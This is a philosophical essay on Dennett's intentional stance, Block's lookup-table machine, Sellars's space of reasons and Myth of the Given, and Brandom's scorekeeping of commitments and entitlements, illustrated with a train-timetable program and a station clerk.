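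McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework does not yet determine which of the permitted ascriptions are better. Preferring ascriptions that compress the description of a system's behaviour would rule out the trick, because the belief it relies on has to spell out everything the system does and so takes as long to state as a plain list. The observer would still have some influence, since the length of a stated goal depends on the language she uses, but this matters much less when she is describing forty thousand moves than when she is describing forty.

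### The right behaviour for the wrong reasons

Compression measures behaviour, and different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Dennett makes this point with a second set of frames. He scattered black dots thickly around five centre lines and thinly elsewhere, then sharpened the pattern by repeatedly picking three neighbouring dots and giving them all the majority colour. The process never used the rule "ten black, ten white", but it produced something very like the bars. Dennett thinks it can be reasonable to call both sets bars and ignore how they arose. He therefore rejects Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are real only if there are matching sentence-like structures in the brain.

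In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the American philosopher Ned Block defends "psychologism", the doctrine that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it processes information. Two systems could therefore behave alike in every actual and possible situation even though one was fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all. Block does not require the processing to be like ours. If we traded with Martians, enjoyed their films and then discovered that their minds worked on quite different principles, he says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

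Block's example of an unintelligent system is an imaginary machine that looks up its answers. Its programmers have written down every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. If the judge says that a train timetable has changed, the machine replies sensibly without working anything out about trains. Block credits the intelligence in its replies to the programmers. By Dennett's definition, the machine seems to be a believer for an hour, since anyone can predict it by treating it as one.

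Block's lookup table would be far too big to build. If a judge had only a thousand possible remarks at each of thirty turns, there would be 10⁹⁰ conversations to store, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any talker we meet must therefore produce its answers in a way that needs far less storage. This supports Dennett's claim that if we can predict a system richly and reliably, there are severe limits on what can be inside it. But Block's claim is about what intelligence is, and it requires only that the machine be possible in principle, so the table's size helps defend the intentional stance as a method but not as a definition of intelligence.

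Some critics agree with Block that the machine is unintelligent but deny that its inner workings are the reason. They compare it to a suitor who recites love poetry while a friend whispers the lines to him, since neither composes the remarks. This seems right about the suitor, but it is hard to explain why the machine's remarks are not its own without mentioning its lookup table, which is part of its inner workings.

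A better response is to apply compression to the machine as well as to its behaviour. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. The network only reacts to the current position, without searching ahead, yet it can choose strong moves and strongly invites the intentional stance. A table with an entry for every Go position would be vastly larger than the network. So the lookup machine's fault is that it stores every case separately, and an account of belief could require the system itself to be much more compact than a list of its responses. This accepts Block's point that a system's internal workings matter, and it still counts his Martians as intelligent.

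Looking for beliefs among the machine's inner states works less well. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo pair a system's internal states with beliefs and check whether the states change as rational beliefs should. The lookup machine might well pass this check, because its state could be a record of the conversation so far, and an observer could pair each record with whatever a rational listener would believe after hearing that conversation. McGregor and colleagues note that the conditions for a consistent interpretation of this general kind are fairly weak.

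In *Sense and Content* (1983), the British philosopher Christopher Peacocke describes a human-looking body that a computer on Mars controls by radio. The computer uses a vast stored list of what a typical human would do after any history of stimulation. The body behaves like a person, so the intentional stance predicts it, but Peacocke denies that it has a mind. Distance alone can't be the reason, because in Dennett's story *Where Am I?* a man whose brain sits in a vat and controls his body by radio still thinks. The problem seems to be the list, which a compactness requirement rules out as it did Block's table.

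If a Martian operator replaces the list, somebody is now thinking, but an observer who says that the body wants tea is wrong about both who has the desire and what the desire is. The operator wants the neighbours to think that the body wants tea. Both ascriptions predict the same behaviour until he gets bored or the radio fails.

### Two observers, two patterns

Even observers who ignore the mechanism may find different patterns in the same behaviour. Dennett imagines two such observers, Brown and Jones, who each attribute beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Their accounts mostly agree, and each would make money by betting on his own. But Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can attribute his mistake to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett holds that there might be no further fact that would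 make one account true and the other false.

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher with a similar view of belief, compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett objects that the two scales never give conflicting accounts of the weather, whereas Brown and Jones sometimes bet on different outcomes.

Comparing compression doesn't always show which of two interpretations is better, but it does reveal a difficulty. Suppose two people each predict 24 of the forty chess moves, so each needs about 117 bits to encode them all. They are both right about 16 moves, and each is right alone about another 8. If a third person averages their probabilities, she needs fewer than 90 bits. Over enough games, she would save more bits than it takes to state a second method, so by Dennett's test her pattern is the better one.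 Yet she is hedging between two sets of beliefs rather than ascribing one to the machine. If Ella's behaviour were like this, the best description of it would not be an intentional interpretation.

Observers can also ascribe different beliefs without disagreeing about behaviour. McGregor and colleagues describe an agent that needs to succeed just once. Nine times out of ten, its first step succeeds and it enters environment X. Otherwise it fails and enters Y. The agent can't tell which environment it is in. Action A would bring a second success in X, which is worth nothing, while action B would bring a first success in Y, so the agent should choose B. One observer can say the agent believes it is in Y, and another that it thinks it is probably in X but has nothing left to gain there. Both descriptions fit everything the agent does, although most people would find the second more natural.

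John Haugeland, an American philosopher, asks what the patterns are made of. In the frames, the dots are there before anyone looks for bars. In *Pattern and Being* (1993), he argues that chess is different, because pushing a piece of wood counts as moving a rook only where players insist on the rules for rooks. Recognising a chess move therefore involves holding what happens to a standard. The calculation above relied on such a standard when it counted thirty legal options for the machine, since the laws of physics don't determine which moves are legal. This doesn't show that the pattern is unreal, because the opponent still saves her 80 bits. But those are bits in a description of chess, and somebody must first decide that the machine's electrical signals are chess moves.

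One way to control such decisions is to take the complexity of the interpretation into account. According to a summary by Geometry Matters, the philosopher Tyler Millhouse argues that a pattern is less likely to be real the more complex the interpretation it requires. This would count against a game of chess that someone found in the weather by using a codebook as long as the game. The chess player in the Game of Life would be more likely to be real, since one codebook would work for every game it played.

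### Success in new settings

All these tests use behaviour that somebody has already seen or imagined. In the experiment by Orseau and colleagues, the balloons never moved, so a triangle that wanted the magenta balloon would have taken the same route as one that wanted to reach the square the balloon was on. We therefore can't tell which of the two the triangle wanted from the odds of 900 to 1 that it was an agent. If someone moved the balloon, we would predict different routes for the two goals.

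Some people who worry about artificial intelligence raise this objection to defining an agent as something whose behavior can be predicted from the intentional stance. They fear what a system might do in a situation nobody has tried, and they can't tell what to expect there just from its predictability in familiar situations.

A defender of Dennett can say that the stance must also succeed in new settings before we trust it. Dennett does require an intentional system to be reliably and "voluminously" predictable, which a few runs on one grid would not establish. But an observer often needs to know what to expect before the system enters a new setting, and then she has to rely on something besides how well the stance has predicted so far. With people, she has a long record of how they cope with new towns, jobs and illnesses, and some idea of what made them that way. With the triangle, it would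 help to know whether its designer had trained it with the balloon in many different places or always in the same corner.

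## Sellars on the space of reasons

When the travel program replied that the 9.40 misses the connection, the traveller asked whether this was a good reason to take the 9.10. The clerk can't answer him by forecasting the program's replies, because her forecasts could be just as accurate if the program were wrong about every train. Sellars thought that people take up this kind of question about reasons whenever they call something knowledge.

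### Calling a state knowledge

Sellars introduces the space of reasons in section 36 of *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*. He writes that when we say someone is in a state of knowing, we are "placing it in the logical space of reasons", which he explains as the space of justifying and being able to justify what one says. We are not giving an empirical description of that state.

Suppose a woman and a man both believe that the 9.10 leaves from platform 4. She read it on the departure board and he guessed. Both will walk to platform 4 and be right, but only she knows. We can describe a difference between them without using the word "know", since light from the board reached her eyes and not his. Saying that she knows adds that reading the board entitles her to say "platform 4", and that she could give it as her reason if asked. Sellars thought that no description of what happened, however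 detailed, could amount to that further claim. He compared trying to analyse knowledge without it to the "naturalistic fallacy", the supposed mistake in ethics of defining "good" in purely natural terms, such as "pleasant".

The philosopher John McDowell, in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, thinks the phrase "empirical description" was badly chosen. The first passenger's knowledge of the platform is a fact that an onlooker can discover by observation. In his view, the way we make sense of her is what is special. We explain her belief by showing that it was reasonable given what she had read, whereas a physicist explains an event by showing that it is an instance of what regularly happens.

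McDowell also points out that Sellars applies the idea to much more than knowledge. A person thinking of a celestial city and a person to whom a tie looks green in bad light need not know anything, but both are using concepts, and Sellars places both in the space of reasons. The idea is therefore relevant to thinking in general. The man on the platform who expects the abolished 9.25 train is mistaken, but we can still ask him why he expects it and show him the new timetable.

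### The argument against the Given

If every reason needed another reason, justification would never end. Many philosophers concluded that some knowledge needs no support, and they usually looked for it in perception. Sellars called this idea the Myth of the Given. As he defines it, the Given would consist of facts that people can know without inferring them or knowing anything else, and that settle all other factual disputes.

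Sellars holds that knowing something without inferring it can still require other knowledge, and his argument depends on this claim. A chess player can see that her king is in check without inferring it, but she couldn't see this if she didn't know how the pieces move.

He begins with sense-datum theories. These hold that when someone sees a red apple, or merely seems to see one, she directly senses something red, called a sense datum. According to Sellars, their classical defenders accept three claims that cannot all be true:

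- Anyone who senses a red sense datum knows, without inferring it, that it is red.
- Nobody has to learn to sense.
- People do have to learn to know that something is red, or that it is of any other kind.

If sensing is knowing and doesn't have to be learned, a newborn baby can know that something is red without having learned to, which contradicts the last claim. A theorist who denies that sensing is knowing can keep sensations, but only as events that happen to people, which may be necessary for knowledge but are not themselves knowledge. If he says instead that people learn to sense, his sense data are no longer like itches and tickles, which babies have without learning. And if he says that nobody has to learn to classify things, he goes against most of the empiricist tradition. Sellars himself denies that sensing is knowing.

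Tom Vinci (2017), in *The Missing Argument in Sellars's Case against Classical Sense Datum Theory*, finds several puzzles in this passage and reconstructs the argument to resolve them. Sellars supports the claim about learning mainly by saying that empirically minded philosophers are inclined to accept it, so he shows that those philosophers have to change their view but doesn't refute someone who thinks babies are born able to sort colours.

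Sellars also explains why sense data seemed so attractive. A person who sees an apple may be mistaken about it, but it makes no sense to call a sensation mistaken, so sensations looked like perfect knowledge. Sellars replies that sensations such as headaches can't be mistaken because they aren't about anything, which means they can't be correct either.

### Why "this is green" takes more than a reliable response

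Somebody who gives up sense data may still look for the Given in ordinary reports such as "This is green". Nobody has to infer that a tie is green when it is in front of her in daylight. Perhaps her report expresses knowledge simply because she has learned to make it when she is looking at something green in standard conditions. Sellars connects this proposal with what the British philosopher H. H. Price called the "thermometer view", since a thermometer also responds reliably to its surroundings. His argument against it has these steps:

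1. A report expresses knowledge only if it has authority, which means that it deserves to be believed.
2. "This is green" has authority because it is reliable. If someone says it in standard conditions, others can infer that something green is there.
3. For the report to express the speaker's own knowledge, she must recognise its authority.
4. She must therefore know that her saying "This is green" in standard conditions is a reliable sign of something green.
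5. She can't know this general fact unless she knows many other things, including which conditions are standard.
6. So "This is green" never expresses knowledge that someone could have without knowing anything else.

A thermometer's reading has authority because we can infer from it that the room is at 20 degrees. But the thermometer does not recognise that its reading is a sign of anything, so only we know the temperature.

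Earlier in the essay, Sellars tells a story about John, who sells ties. John has only seen them in daylight, and he always gets their colours right. Then he installs electric light. He offers his neighbour Jim what he calls a handsome green tie, and Jim takes him outside, where they both see that it is blue. John first thinks that the tie was green indoors. He has to learn that ties don't change colour when people carry them into the street, and that electric light is bad for judging colours. After that, in the shop, he says only that the tie looks green.

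According to Sellars, a person who says that a tie looks green is reporting an experience that inclines him to say "It is green", while declining to endorse that claim. On this account, John must know how to claim that something is green before he can say that it looks green. "It looks green" is therefore not an example of the Given, even though John can hardly be wrong about it.

The most doubtful step in the argument is the requirement that the speaker recognise her own authority. A three-year-old who has never thought about lighting can fetch the green cup whenever anyone asks, and most parents would say that she knows which cup is green. Reliabilists, who hold that a true belief can be knowledge if a reliable process produced it, agree. Sellars's requirement is more convincing as an account of when a speaker is answerable for a report, so that others can properly ask her for reasons and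 criticise her if the reasons fail. The child can't explain how she can tell the colour in this light, and it would be silly to blame her for that. Her reliable response may still be a humbler kind of knowledge, but reliability alone doesn't enable anyone to discuss whether the cup is green.

The argument may also seem circular. People learn from particular cases that their colour reports are reliable, but they apparently couldn't have observed those cases without already knowing that their reports were reliable. Sellars replies that the learner need not have known the facts at the time. As a child she said "green" in front of green things only out of habit. Now that she has the concepts, she can remember that the things were green and that she said so, and cite this as evidence. In the same way, a man can remember that his nursery window had bars, although he didn't know then what bars were.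 But few people remember learning their colours, so most of us probably rely more on the fact that others rarely correct us.

Sellars still thinks knowledge depends on observation. General beliefs rest on observation reports, and those reports rest in a different way on general beliefs about when to trust them. He thinks empirical knowledge is rational because it is self-correcting and "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once". The traveller does this on a small scale when he uses what he knows about Sunday's timetable to challenge the program's claim about the 9.40.

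### Three kinds of move in a language

A child can make the sound "green" without saying that anything is green. In *Meaning as Functional Classification*, Sellars (1974) explains the difference by what else a speaker does with the word. He compares an utterance to placing a pawn on a chessboard, which is a move in the game only because of the other things pawns do.

A speaker makes what Sellars calls a "language entry transition" when he responds to something he perceives with an appropriate claim, as when a traveller glances at the departure board and thinks, "The 9.10 is cancelled." The traveller makes an "intra-linguistic move" when he goes from this claim to another, such as "So I'll miss the connection unless I leave earlier." He makes a "language departure transition" when he thinks, "I will now go to platform 2," and walks there. Only the intra-linguistic move is an inference, because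 he doesn't deduce the cancellation from anything and his walk is not a claim.

A thermostat responds to the temperature and turns off the boiler, so it has something like Sellars's moves from perception into language and from language into action, but it makes no inferences between the two. Brandom's parrot, taught to say "red" when it sees something red, makes only the first move.

Some inferences are valid because of logical words such as "all" and "not". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, Sellars thought that other inferences, such as "It is raining, so the street will be wet", are good without any added premise and help determine what "raining" means. He thought the combinations of statements that speakers avoid were even more important. If Tom says "It is not raining" but is equally ready to say "It is raining and it is not raining" when the weather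 matters to him, he has only uttered noises.

This leads Sellars to an unusual view of meaning, on which "'Rot' means red" tells an English speaker that "rot" has the same role in German as "red" has in English. He denies that the sentence reports a relation between a German word and a colour. "'Und' means and" works in the same way, although nobody could point to an object that "and" stands for.

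Christopher Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars does not clearly explain what these moves and transitions are. The objection seems fair in at least one respect, because it is unclear how many inferences a child can miss and still mean rain by "rain". A child who grows up in a desert without streets, for example, may never infer wet streets from rain. The theory is more useful for comparing two speakers' words than for deciding exactly when a learner has become a speaker.

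### Rules for what ought to be

Children learn to make these moves before they can understand any rule about them. If learning to speak meant obeying rules, a child would already need a language to understand the rules, and could never learn her first one. Sellars avoids this problem by distinguishing rules about what someone ought to do from rules about what ought to be.

An ought-to-do rule prescribes an action, such as a station porter winding the clock on Mondays. An ought-to-be rule prescribes how something should be, whether or not that thing can understand the rule. For example, a station clock ought to strike on the hour. A clock that strikes late is faulty, but it has not disobeyed anyone. Ought-to-be rules also apply to people, who ought to feel sorrow for the bereaved even though nobody can feel sorrow just by deciding to.

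A parent who thinks her son ought to call red things "red" will conclude that she ought to praise him when he does and correct him when he doesn't. The boy conforms to the first rule, an ought-to-be, because she obeys the second, an ought-to-do. Sellars calls what the boy learns "pattern-governed behaviour". Training strengthens the responses that fit the pattern and weakens the others, so his behaviour comes to fit it without his intending that. Natural selection produced the dances of bees in a similar way, but the boy's trainers had the rule in mind, so the rule helps explain what he says.

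At first, the boy's noises are words only "by courtesy and anticipation". His mother can call an answer wrong by a standard that he cannot state. Later he learns to talk about words as well as things, and then he can criticise other speakers, train himself and even propose better rules. Sellars thinks the child gropes towards all of this at once, and he warns against imagining it as a layer cake, with words for things at the bottom and talk about words on top.

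Adults don't make these moves by obeying rules either. Sellars compares two men who both say "All men are mortal" and then "No non-mortals are men". Jones infers the second sentence from the first. Smith reasons that if he is entitled to say the first, he is entitled to say the second, and then says both. Smith has drawn a conclusion about what he may say, not about mortals.

Ought-to-be rules apply to a station clock as well as to a child, so being subject to them does not make something a speaker. A parent has a reason to treat the child differently from the clock because the child can learn to apply the rules himself. She therefore has to talk to him as if he means what he says before he fully does.

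### Jones and the theory of thoughts

Sellars extends this account from speech to silent thought through the story of Jones, an imaginary genius who was the first to credit his neighbours with inner speech. A hungry man sometimes says "Here is an edible object" and eats it, and sometimes eats without saying anything. Jones proposes that in both cases the real cause of the eating, given the man's hunger, is an inner utterance of that sentence.

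Jones models thoughts on speech, but Sellars points out that a theory built on a model comes with a commentary, which limits the comparison. Someone who pictures the molecules of a gas as tiny billiard balls doesn't expect them to be red or white. Similarly, Jones assumes that inner speech, like speech aloud, can be about things and can be true or false, but not that it makes a sound or that a hidden tongue produces it. He doesn't know what thoughts are made of, and Sellars allows that they may turn out to be events in the brain.

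Jones then teaches the theory to his neighbours. When Tom watches Dick, he can tell from Dick's behaviour that Dick is thinking that it will rain. At first, Dick can say this about himself only by using the same evidence. Jones trains him by applauding when Dick says "I am thinking that it will rain" and Dick's behaviour strongly supports it, and frowning when it doesn't. Eventually Dick can report his thoughts fairly reliably without observing his own behaviour. Each person ends up with special access to his own thoughts, even though the concept of a thought was introduced to explain other people's behaviour.

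Jones's method has much in common with the intentional stance. He ascribes thoughts to people on the evidence of what they do, and anyone who accepts his theory can predict that a hungry man who thinks something is edible will eat it. But Jones is looking for the causes of behaviour, while Dennett requires only that the predictions succeed. If one of Jones's neighbours turned out to run on a lookup table like Block's, with no inner episodes resembling speech, Jones's theory would be false of that neighbour even if it still predicted his behaviour correctly.

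Before Jones came along, his neighbours could also challenge one another's statements. They could ask a man why he had said that some berries were edible and tell him that he was wrong. Because Jones models thoughts on statements, they can now challenge the man's thoughts too. Dennett's observer also relies on norms, since she works out what an agent ought to believe, but she uses them to predict what the agent will do and revises her prediction if it does something else. Jones's neighbours may instead tell the man that he ought to have looked more closely at the berries.

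### Persons, rights and duties

In *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962), Sellars turns from thoughts to the persons who have them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the essay contrasts two pictures of the world. The "manifest image" is the framework of ordinary life, in which persons act for reasons and others criticise or support what they do. The "scientific image" is meant to describe and explain the world completely, and scientists build it by postulating things that nobody can observe directly, such as subatomic particles.

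At the end of the essay, Sellars asks how persons could fit into the scientific image. He holds that when we say a man wanted to do one thing, thought it his duty to do another and was forced to do a third, we do more than describe him as we would a scientific specimen. To regard a "featherless biped" as a person, in his view, is to see oneself as "bound up in a network of rights and duties" with it.

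Sellars holds that the principles of a community are its members' most general shared intentions about how they will behave. He concludes that recognising something as a person, whether it is a biped, a dolphin or a Martian, requires thoughts of the form "We shall do actions of this kind in circumstances of that kind". Someone who has such a thought is rehearsing an intention, not classifying or explaining anything.

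This ties recognition to conduct, because people normally act on their intentions when they can. If a man says he intends to catch the 9.10, and then sits at home with nothing to stop him leaving, we begin to doubt that he intended to catch it. If a landlady says her lodger is a person but never lets this affect how she treats him, she has classified him as a person without recognising him as one in Sellars's sense. Griffin Klemick, in *Sellars' Metaethical Quasi-Realism*, finds the same connection in Sellars's account of morality. On his interpretation, a statement about what someone morally ought to do expresses a collective intention, which derives from a shared commitment to the general welfare.

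A slave owner who argues with his slaves and punishes them for lying is a harder case. He treats them as answerable for what they say, but he assigns them many duties and almost no rights. Sellars says in the same essay that a person's widest community consists of everyone with whom he can have meaningful discourse. By this standard, the slaves already belong to the owner's community, so he has no good ground for leaving them out when he thinks about what "we" shall do. But how much he owes them still depends on the content of the shared intentions. Being able to reason together may support a duty to listen, but a right to go free needs further argument.

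### Norms in a world of causes

Sellars holds that in describing and explaining the world, "science is the measure of all things". This makes it hard to see where rights, duties and justifications fit in, since no instrument detects them. It seems he must either reduce norms to facts about behaviour, which he refuses to do, or admit that science leaves something out.

James O'Shea (2018), in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*, defends Sellars against a narrower form of this worry. If the meaning of a word depends on norms of inference, it is unclear how the theory can account for reports such as "This is green", which nobody infers. O'Shea finds the answer in Sellars's many-layered account of language and its ought-to-be rules, and the same rules help with the general objection. A parent who says that her son ought to call a red ball "red" is not describing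 him, so what she says can't conflict with a scientific description of him. But because she accepts the rule, she praises and corrects him, and he comes to call red things "red" regularly. A scientist can explain this regularity by the boy's training, the parent's habits by her own training, and so on back to natural selection, without saying that anyone ought to do anything.

Sellars makes a similar point about meaning. Someone who says that "Es regnet" means it is raining implies that German speakers' utterances of it have much the same causes and effects as English speakers' utterances of "It is raining". His statement would be useless if it did not imply this, but it is not shorthand for a statement about causes and effects. In the same way, statements about what people ought to do can't be translated into statements about what is the case, although ordinary causes lead people to live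 by norms.

Esfeld and Köstner (2022), in *Normative relations, mind points and social ontology*, argue that Sellars's rejection of the Given commits us to accepting persons as basic constituents of reality, defined by social and normative relations that nothing else can explain away, and that the scientific image is therefore incomplete. Sellars can resist this conclusion, because a way of talking may be indispensable without naming an extra ingredient of the world. For example, nobody can play chess without the idea of a legal move, but legality is not an additional object alongside the board and pieces.

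His answer works less well when communities disagree. If "ought" expresses what we intend, a community whose members all intend to ignore strangers does not violate its own intentions by ignoring them. Sellars can criticise its members only if the strangers already count among "us". His remark about meaningful discourse implies that they do, since the members could talk with them. But the members may reply that the remark only expresses an intention they don't share.

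## Brandom on keeping track of what a speaker is committed to

Sellars wrote that calling a state knowledge places it in the space of reasons, but he said little about how people do this from one remark to the next. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom describes it as a practice in which everyone in a conversation keeps track of what the others have committed themselves to by speaking, and whether they were entitled to say it.

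### The parrot that says "red"

Brandom asks how a person who reports that something is red differs from a parrot trained to say "Raawk, that's red" in front of red things (quoted in Sarkar, 2018, *A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI*). Both respond reliably to red things, so either will do if we only want a detector of them.

Brandom answers that the person can use the claim in reasoning. She treats it as a reason to say that the thing is coloured and not to say that it is green. If the thing is a railway signal, she concludes that the train must stop. The parrot draws no conclusions. Its trainer could teach it to add "coloured" after "red", but this would only make its response longer unless the parrot also treated the first word as a reason for the second. Brandom makes a similar point about iron, which reliably rusts in damp air without judging that the air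 is damp.

Philosophers call this view inferentialism because it explains what a claim means by the inferences that lead to it and from it. Following Sellars, Brandom argues in *From Empiricism to Expressivism* that even a report that nobody infers has content only because it is connected to other beliefs that people do reach by inference.

### Commitment and entitlement

A speaker who makes a claim is committed to it and to whatever follows from it. She is entitled to the claim if she has the standing to make it, which others may ask her to show. *Making ‘Reasons’ Explicit* identifies commitment and entitlement as the two primitive normative concepts in Brandom's account, meaning that he uses them to explain speech and thought without defining them in simpler terms.

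A person can have a commitment without an entitlement, or the reverse. The man who guessed that the 9.10 leaves from platform 4 was committed to that claim but not entitled to it. A juror who has heard good but inconclusive evidence that a witness lied may be entitled to say so, but she hasn't committed herself if she decides to wait.

Brandom credits Kant with the idea that people are responsible for their judgments and so have a standing obligation to have reasons for them. But Brandom thinks that people usually let a claim stand until someone challenges it, normally by making a conflicting claim, which the challenger may then have to defend too. Asking "Why?" after every answer, as a child might, does not show that nobody is entitled to any claim. If every claim had to be justified before it could stand, we would face the regress that led philosophers to look for the Given.

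A speaker can meet a challenge by giving a reason, pointing out that she is a reliable observer, or referring the challenger to whoever told her. If the traveller tells his wife that the 9.40 misses the connection and she asks how he knows, he can tell her to ask the program.

Brandom distinguishes three ways in which one claim can affect a speaker's standing to make another:

- Commitment carries over from "This is red" to "This is coloured". Anyone who makes the first claim is committed to the second.
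- Entitlement carries over from "The board shows the 9.10 as on time" to "The 9.10 will leave on time". Someone who makes the first claim has a good reason to make the second, but she can consistently decline to.
- "This is red all over" and "This is green all over" are incompatible, which means that commitment to either one rules out entitlement to the other.

Brandom also uses incompatibility to test what follows from what. One claim implies another if everything incompatible with the second is also incompatible with the first. Anything that rules out "This is coloured", such as "This is colourless", also rules out "This is red", so "This is red" implies "This is coloured". The reverse does not hold, because "This is green all over" rules out "This is red" but not "This is coloured".

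Brandom uses the term "scorekeeping" for tracking what speakers are committed and entitled to. In *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, he says that a speech act's significance is the difference it makes to which commitments and entitlements people attribute to others and acknowledge as their own.

### A scorecard for the 9.40

Suppose the 9.40 train arrives at 10.25. Until Sunday the connection left at 10.20, and now it leaves at 10.35. The station clerk, who hasn't heard about the change, stops forecasting the program's advice and keeps score on its exchange with the traveller.

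| What happens | The program's commitments | Its entitlements, on the clerk's score | The traveller's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program replies that the connection leaves at 10.20, so the 9.40 misses it | The connection leaves at 10.20; the 9.40 misses it | Both claims, since nobody has challenged them | None yet |
| The traveller quotes Sunday's notice, which gives 10.35 | The same | Neither claim | The connection leaves at 10.35; the 9.40 catches it |
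| The program withdraws its claim and accepts the new time | The connection leaves at 10.35; the 9.40 catches it | Both claims, because of the notice | The same |

The challenge removes the program's entitlement to its claim that the connection leaves at 10.20, but the program is still committed to that claim. Because it can no longer defend the claim, it ought to withdraw it. If it just repeats the old time, the clerk will keep the commitment on her card, treat the program as not entitled to it, and stop passing its advice to other passengers.

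The withdrawal also affects claims that nobody mentioned. Nobody challenged the program's claim that the 9.40 arrives at 10.25, so it is still committed to that. Together with the connection's new departure time, this commits it to the claim that the traveller has ten minutes to change trains, whether or not it ever works this out. Its advice to take the 9.10 has lost its original support, though it may still be good advice for another reason, since the 9.10 also catches the connection. But if the program says "I stand corrected" and then tells the next passenger that the 9.40 misses the connection, it has not withdrawn its claim.

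The traveller would keep a different score, because he had read the notice beforehand and so never counted the program as entitled to its claim. Brandom took the comparison with keeping score from the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote about baseball. Unlike a baseball game, a conversation has no umpire, and each party keeps a separate score that may be wrong.

Sarkar, who wanted to use Brandom's ideas to redesign a machine-learning algorithm, describes the practice as a game with counters. A player who puts a counter in her commitment box must also add every counter that follows from it. If another player refuses to accept a claim, she must take its counter out of her entitlement box. Actions count as moves too. In Sarkar's example, signing a job offer commits an employee to arriving at nine and wearing a bow tie, and the personnel manager may reject her claim to a travel allowance.

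People could do much of this without words for it. The word "if" lets the clerk say "If the connection leaves at 10.20, the 9.40 misses it," which states an inference she had previously only drawn. Other people can then dispute the inference. Brandom calls this making the inference explicit. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism*, Brandom (2018) says that logical and normative words let us talk about what we are saying and doing when we speak, and that people find these words puzzling only if they expect them to describe the world.

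According to Sarkar, Brandom ranks simple performers such as the parrot below rational beings, who can give and ask for reasons, and puts logical beings, who also have the words to discuss their reasoning, at the top. Some critics doubt that anyone could be rational in this sense without being logical. Challenging a claim seems hard without a word like "why" or "not", although a listener could show that she rejects the claim by refusing to act on it.

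### Neither regularities nor rules

The clerk's scorecard assumes that there are correct and incorrect moves. In the first chapter of the book, Brandom asks what makes them so.

Perhaps speaking correctly is just speaking as people regularly do. Brandom objects, following Wittgenstein, that any finite series of performances fits many different regularities. Suppose a pupil has written 2, 4, 6. If he continues with 8, he has followed the formula 2n. If he continues with 14, he has followed

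2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3),

which also gives 2, 4 and 6 for the first three places. Whatever he writes next will fit some formula, so merely requiring him to be regular does not rule anything out.

Dennett's compression test would favour 2n because it is shorter. The test narrows the choice, but it does not make the chosen pattern a standard, just as the 9.10 was still late even though it left at 9.13 every morning.

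Brandom argues that following a rule cannot be what makes every performance correct, because people can apply a rule correctly or incorrectly. If they needed a second rule to tell them how to apply the first, they would need a third rule for the second, and so on. Sellars used a similar regress to show that a child could not learn her first language by obeying rules. Brandom's version also applies to adults who can recite all the rules.

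Lewis Carroll told a story about this problem in logic. Achilles tries to make a tortoise accept a conclusion whose premises it has already accepted. He asks it to accept a further premise, that if the first premises are true, so is the conclusion. The tortoise agrees but still doesn't draw the conclusion, so Achilles has to add another premise, and so on forever. At some point, somebody has to draw the inference without adding a premise. Brandom concludes that explicit rules depend on norms implicit in what people do, which they can follow before anyone states them.

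### How attitudes create commitments

Brandom thinks people create such norms by treating one another's performances as correct or incorrect. He imagines a community whose members may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from a particular tree. Nobody has stated this rule, but the members beat anyone who goes in without a leaf.

If treating an entry as wrong meant only beating the person who entered, the norm would be just a regularity in behavior, and we could not say that people had sometimes beaten the wrong person. So Brandom adds that the penalty may itself be a change in status. For example, someone who enters without a leaf might lose the right to attend the weekly festival. This explains one norm in terms of another, and Brandom accepts that his explanation always relies on norms.

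Brandom's example of a commitment comes from the eighteenth century, when a man who took a shilling from a recruiting officer had enlisted, even if he did not know what taking it meant. Other people could then treat him as bound to serve and punish him if he didn't, though the coin had not changed him physically. Brandom thinks of a claim in much the same way, since a speaker who chooses to make one does not choose everything it commits her to.

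*Brandom on the sources of normativity* calls this first chapter one of the most unsatisfactory parts of the book. The complaint is serious because Brandom wants to base a whole theory of meaning on the idea of a social norm. One worry is that if attitudes create commitments, members of a community who all agree can never be wrong about what they are committed to.

Brandom replies that each scorekeeper distinguishes what a speaker acknowledges from what the speaker is really committed to. Suppose the program says that the train on platform 4 will leave at 9.10, and the clerk knows that this train has a broken engine. She can report that the program has said, of a train with a broken engine, that it will leave at 9.10. The program would not put it that way, but the clerk uses what she takes to be the facts to work out what it is committed to. Someone else may correct her in turn, and no score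 is final, even one the whole community shares.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas doubted that a theory based on social practices could deliver this kind of objectivity. In *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, Brandom calls this doubt understandable. He does explain why every scorekeeper has to distinguish between being right and seeming right to people, but he may not explain what makes one score right if everybody's score could be wrong.

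### Interpreted and interpreting systems

Brandom agrees with Dennett that an observer who ascribes beliefs to a system has to work out what it ought to believe and do. But he thinks Dennett's account doesn't explain what makes the observer's own interpretation about anything. For example, someone playing against a chess computer treats it as wanting to give checkmate, and we can ask what makes her interpretation about the computer. If the answer is that a second observer can interpret her, we can ask the same question about the second observer's interpretation.

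Brandom therefore separates systems that others only interpret from systems that also interpret others. He calls the first sort simple intentional systems, and what their states are about depends on the people who interpret them. The members of a linguistic community interpret one another, so their claims can be about things without an outsider's interpretation. Brandom concludes that only a community can have original intentionality, which is aboutness that does not derive from someone outside. Dennett later replied in an essay on the book.

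Davidson held that conceptual thought requires a background of mutual interpretation. According to Laurier's *Non-Conceptually Contentful Attitudes in Interpretation*, Brandom defends this claim without adding that a thinker must have the concept of a concept. A doorkeeper who turns someone away for not having a ticket treats her as not entitled to enter, and he can do this without any theory of entitlement.

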